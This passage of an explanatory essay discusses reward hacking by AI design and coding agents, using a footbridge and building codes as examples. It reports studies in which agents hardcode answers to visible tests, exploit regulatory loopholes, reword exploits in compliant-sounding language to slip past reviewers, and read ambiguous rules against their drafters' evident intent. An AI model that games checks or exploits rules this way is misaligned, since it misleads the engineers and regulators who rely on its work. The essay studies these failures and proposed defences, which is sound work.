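The city could instead keep the first program and add a rule that the bridge must bounce at least 3 times a second. The program would probably deliver a bridge that bounces almost exactly 3 times a second, and the reviewer's vibration formula would no longer be an independent test. Somebody would still have to think of sideways sway, the height of the railings and passengers who can't climb stairs. Rules about railings and stairs put some information about people into the task, but far less than a record of reviewers' decisions would.

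As a compromise, a language model that has read accident reports and complaints could list what might go wrong with the bridge. An engineer could then decide which items to make constraints and which to hold back for the audit, and an ordinary search routine could size the steel. This keeps most of the benefit of the model's knowledge of people, provided that nobody rewards the model for getting the design approved.

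### How long a held-out check stays independent

*SpecBench* (2026) gives AI coding agents one set of tests and hides another that combines the same features the way a real user would. It measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 points. The gap grows as tasks become more complex. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but failed to share data, while others stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. Structural checkers also tend to test the clauses of a design code one at a time, so a building could pass each check and still have parts that work separately but not together.

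An honest mistake can also produce this kind of gap, so the gap doesn't prove that an agent gamed the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a solution as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The difference matters for repairing the agent, but the footbridge would bounce in both cases.

Hidden tests can also miss a fault. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code found a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because the test cases covered the problem poorly. The researchers found no other hack that passed every hidden test on a clearly worded problem. This is fairly good evidence for hidden tests, but they need to differ from the visible ones in more than the numbers they use. A second strength calculation with slightly different loads would not have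 found the bounce in the footbridge.

Repeated use makes a check less independent, as it does with fire tests. If a held-out check misses 5% of bad designs, a program that submits a different bad design after every rejection has a 64% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts. This is the weaker pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described, and it gets stronger when a program can produce dozens of designs an hour. A reviewer can limit it by allowing only a few submissions, or by learning why a design failed before reviewing the next one.

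### Rediscovering loopholes in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what language models do when they earn points under written rules. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32, they took real regulations from fields such as finance and healthcare and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, then moved those loopholes into invented worlds for the last 20, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read about real institutions.

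The model reads the rules, its role and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model turns the plan into specific actions, works out their consequences from a description hidden from the first model, and adds up the points. A plan that breaks a listed rule gets no reward. A permitted plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six plans in that round. The reward doesn't take the regulation's purpose into account.

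When a loophole works, the system adds a rule to close it and starts the next round with the longer rulebook. After ten rounds, the model's plans had exploited the weaknesses that had prompted 61.25% of the removed amendments, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. Four other models trained the same way reached 46% to 52%. In a simulation of American drug patents, the model found weaknesses in roughly the order that Congress and the Supreme Court had dealt with them, then found others that Congress has discussed but not closed.

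Training explains only part of this result, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning. The same model without this training reached 53.75% when it wrote 60 plans in one go. In the invented worlds, the untrained model reached 60.6%, compared with 52.1% for the trained one. The model had much of the ability before this training, and asking for a high score was enough to bring it out. An agent may therefore find loopholes in a design code even if nobody has trained it on that code.

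The researchers' defenses helped only a little. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. Making its plans less varied during training lowered the average on three rule systems from 70% to 57%. The model often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to earn points. When asked to criticize its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. In longer runs, later plans often relied on the same weakness but described it in more compliant-sounding language, which would make them harder for a reviewer to catch.

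The study's outcomes are simulated, so a plan that scored well might fail in front of a real regulator. Another language model decided which plans matched which amendments. It agreed with the final human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two people who first labeled them had agreed with each other on only 83. The tested model may have reproduced some loopholes from its training data, since the real ones were public knowledge. A later amendment doesn't always show that someone had defeated a rule's purpose in a harmful way. For example, one of the 32 systems concerns an airline's ticket conditions, where the main loser is the airline.

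None of the rule systems that Liu and colleagues describe is an engineering code, so the 61.25% figure is not direct evidence about buildings. A plan for a beam must also pass a check by a physics solver, which clever wording can't influence. But codes contain thresholds, exemptions and alternative methods much like those in the regulations. The English ban on combustible walls, for example, begins at a height of 18 meters. The finding is more likely to apply to such provisions than to a code's strength formulas.

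Liu and colleagues suggest using the same kind of search to test a regulation before it takes effect, with experts checking what it finds. This could work particularly well for design codes, because a committee could optimize a few hundred buildings for cost under a draft code and study the cheapest. The committee would have to assess them with other tests and its own judgment, since they would all comply with the draft.

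### Knowing what people meant

The models in SocioHack had learned from large amounts of human writing, so they had plenty of information about what people want. They exploited the rules anyway, because their reward didn't depend on that information. When asked, the model could recognize the problem in the 37% of cases that it flagged.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) more cleanly separates knowing what a user wants from doing it. The researchers told a model to keep as many objects as it could but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Someone who asks for some pencils almost certainly wants more than one, and all the larger models said so every time when asked separately what the user wanted. Yet Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and did so whether it had 10 objects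 or 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more than one.

A second test used rules of the form "A and B or C", which are easy to write by accident. Suppose a code exempts a building from a fire test if it "has brick walls and is under 18 meters tall or has sprinklers". A 30-meter timber building with sprinklers is exempt if sprinklers alone are enough, but not if the walls must be brick in either case. Choi and colleagues used a card game and tax rules, and repeated each question with the payoffs swapped. In the card game, a model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 out of 100, and one that always chose the profitable reading would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most but scored far below 100.

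The tax results are harder to interpret, because several models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less. Some of their explanations cited the theory that high tax rates reduce revenue. So a model can also be wrong about what the people who wrote a rule wanted.

The researchers wrote the conflicting goals into the instructions, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But an engineer who tells an agent to use as little steel as possible and to comply with the code creates the same kind of conflict. The agent may then interpret an ambiguous clause, such as the one on "filler material" in the English fire guidance, in the way that costs less to build, even if it can predict what the drafters meant. The engineer could ask a second model, which has not been told to save steel, what each unclear clause was meant to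 achieve. The engineer would still need to check its answers, because some models misread the tax question.

### Training for the spirit of the law

A more ambitious idea is to train systems to act on a rule's purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems that follow the law. Developers can use laws as standards for a system's behavior, teach the system how courts interpret unclear rules, or borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes the person it acts for. Kolt and colleagues treat obeying the law as a minimum that other safety methods should build on.

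Kolt and colleagues recognize that a system might obey the wording of a law and defeat its purpose. They suggest training systems in accepted legal reasoning, and possibly having them treat the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of a set of penalties to avoid. Human professions already have rules of this kind. American lawyers may not make frivolous claims, for example, and judges may not interpret a statute in a way that makes it absurd. Kolt and colleagues consider current systems' limited legal reasoning one of the main obstacles.

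A system trained this way might have handled the "filler material" clause correctly. The clause was meant to limit the spread of fire, and a plastic core inside a panel spreads fire, so a reading based on purpose would probably have included the core. Many numbers in codes are much harder to interpret by purpose. NASA's factor of 1.4, for example, originated in a single booster, but nobody could tell that from the number alone. An agent could follow the spirit of such a number only if the committee recorded why it chose the number, what the number covers and when it stops applying.

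Training also requires scoring how well a system followed the spirit of a rule. If a person, or a model that imitates one, gives the score, the system may learn what the scorer accepts, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that developers who train systems to do well on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently teach them to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend additional adversarial testing in situations the standard tests leave out.

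Respecting a rule's purpose can also mean breaking the rule. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a car that exceeds the speed limit in a medical emergency. Regulators did something similar when they certified the Airbus A380 after its wing broke just short of the required load. Giving a design agent the same freedom would be risky, because an agent told to save steel will have a reason to look for exceptions.

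A safer arrangement would let the agent add precautions that the code's purpose seems to call for, but require it to take every proposed exception to an engineer. Similarly, the law of agency sometimes requires agents to seek clarification from the person they act for. Reviewing exceptions would take some of the engineer's time, but it would leave a record of who interpreted the clause and why.
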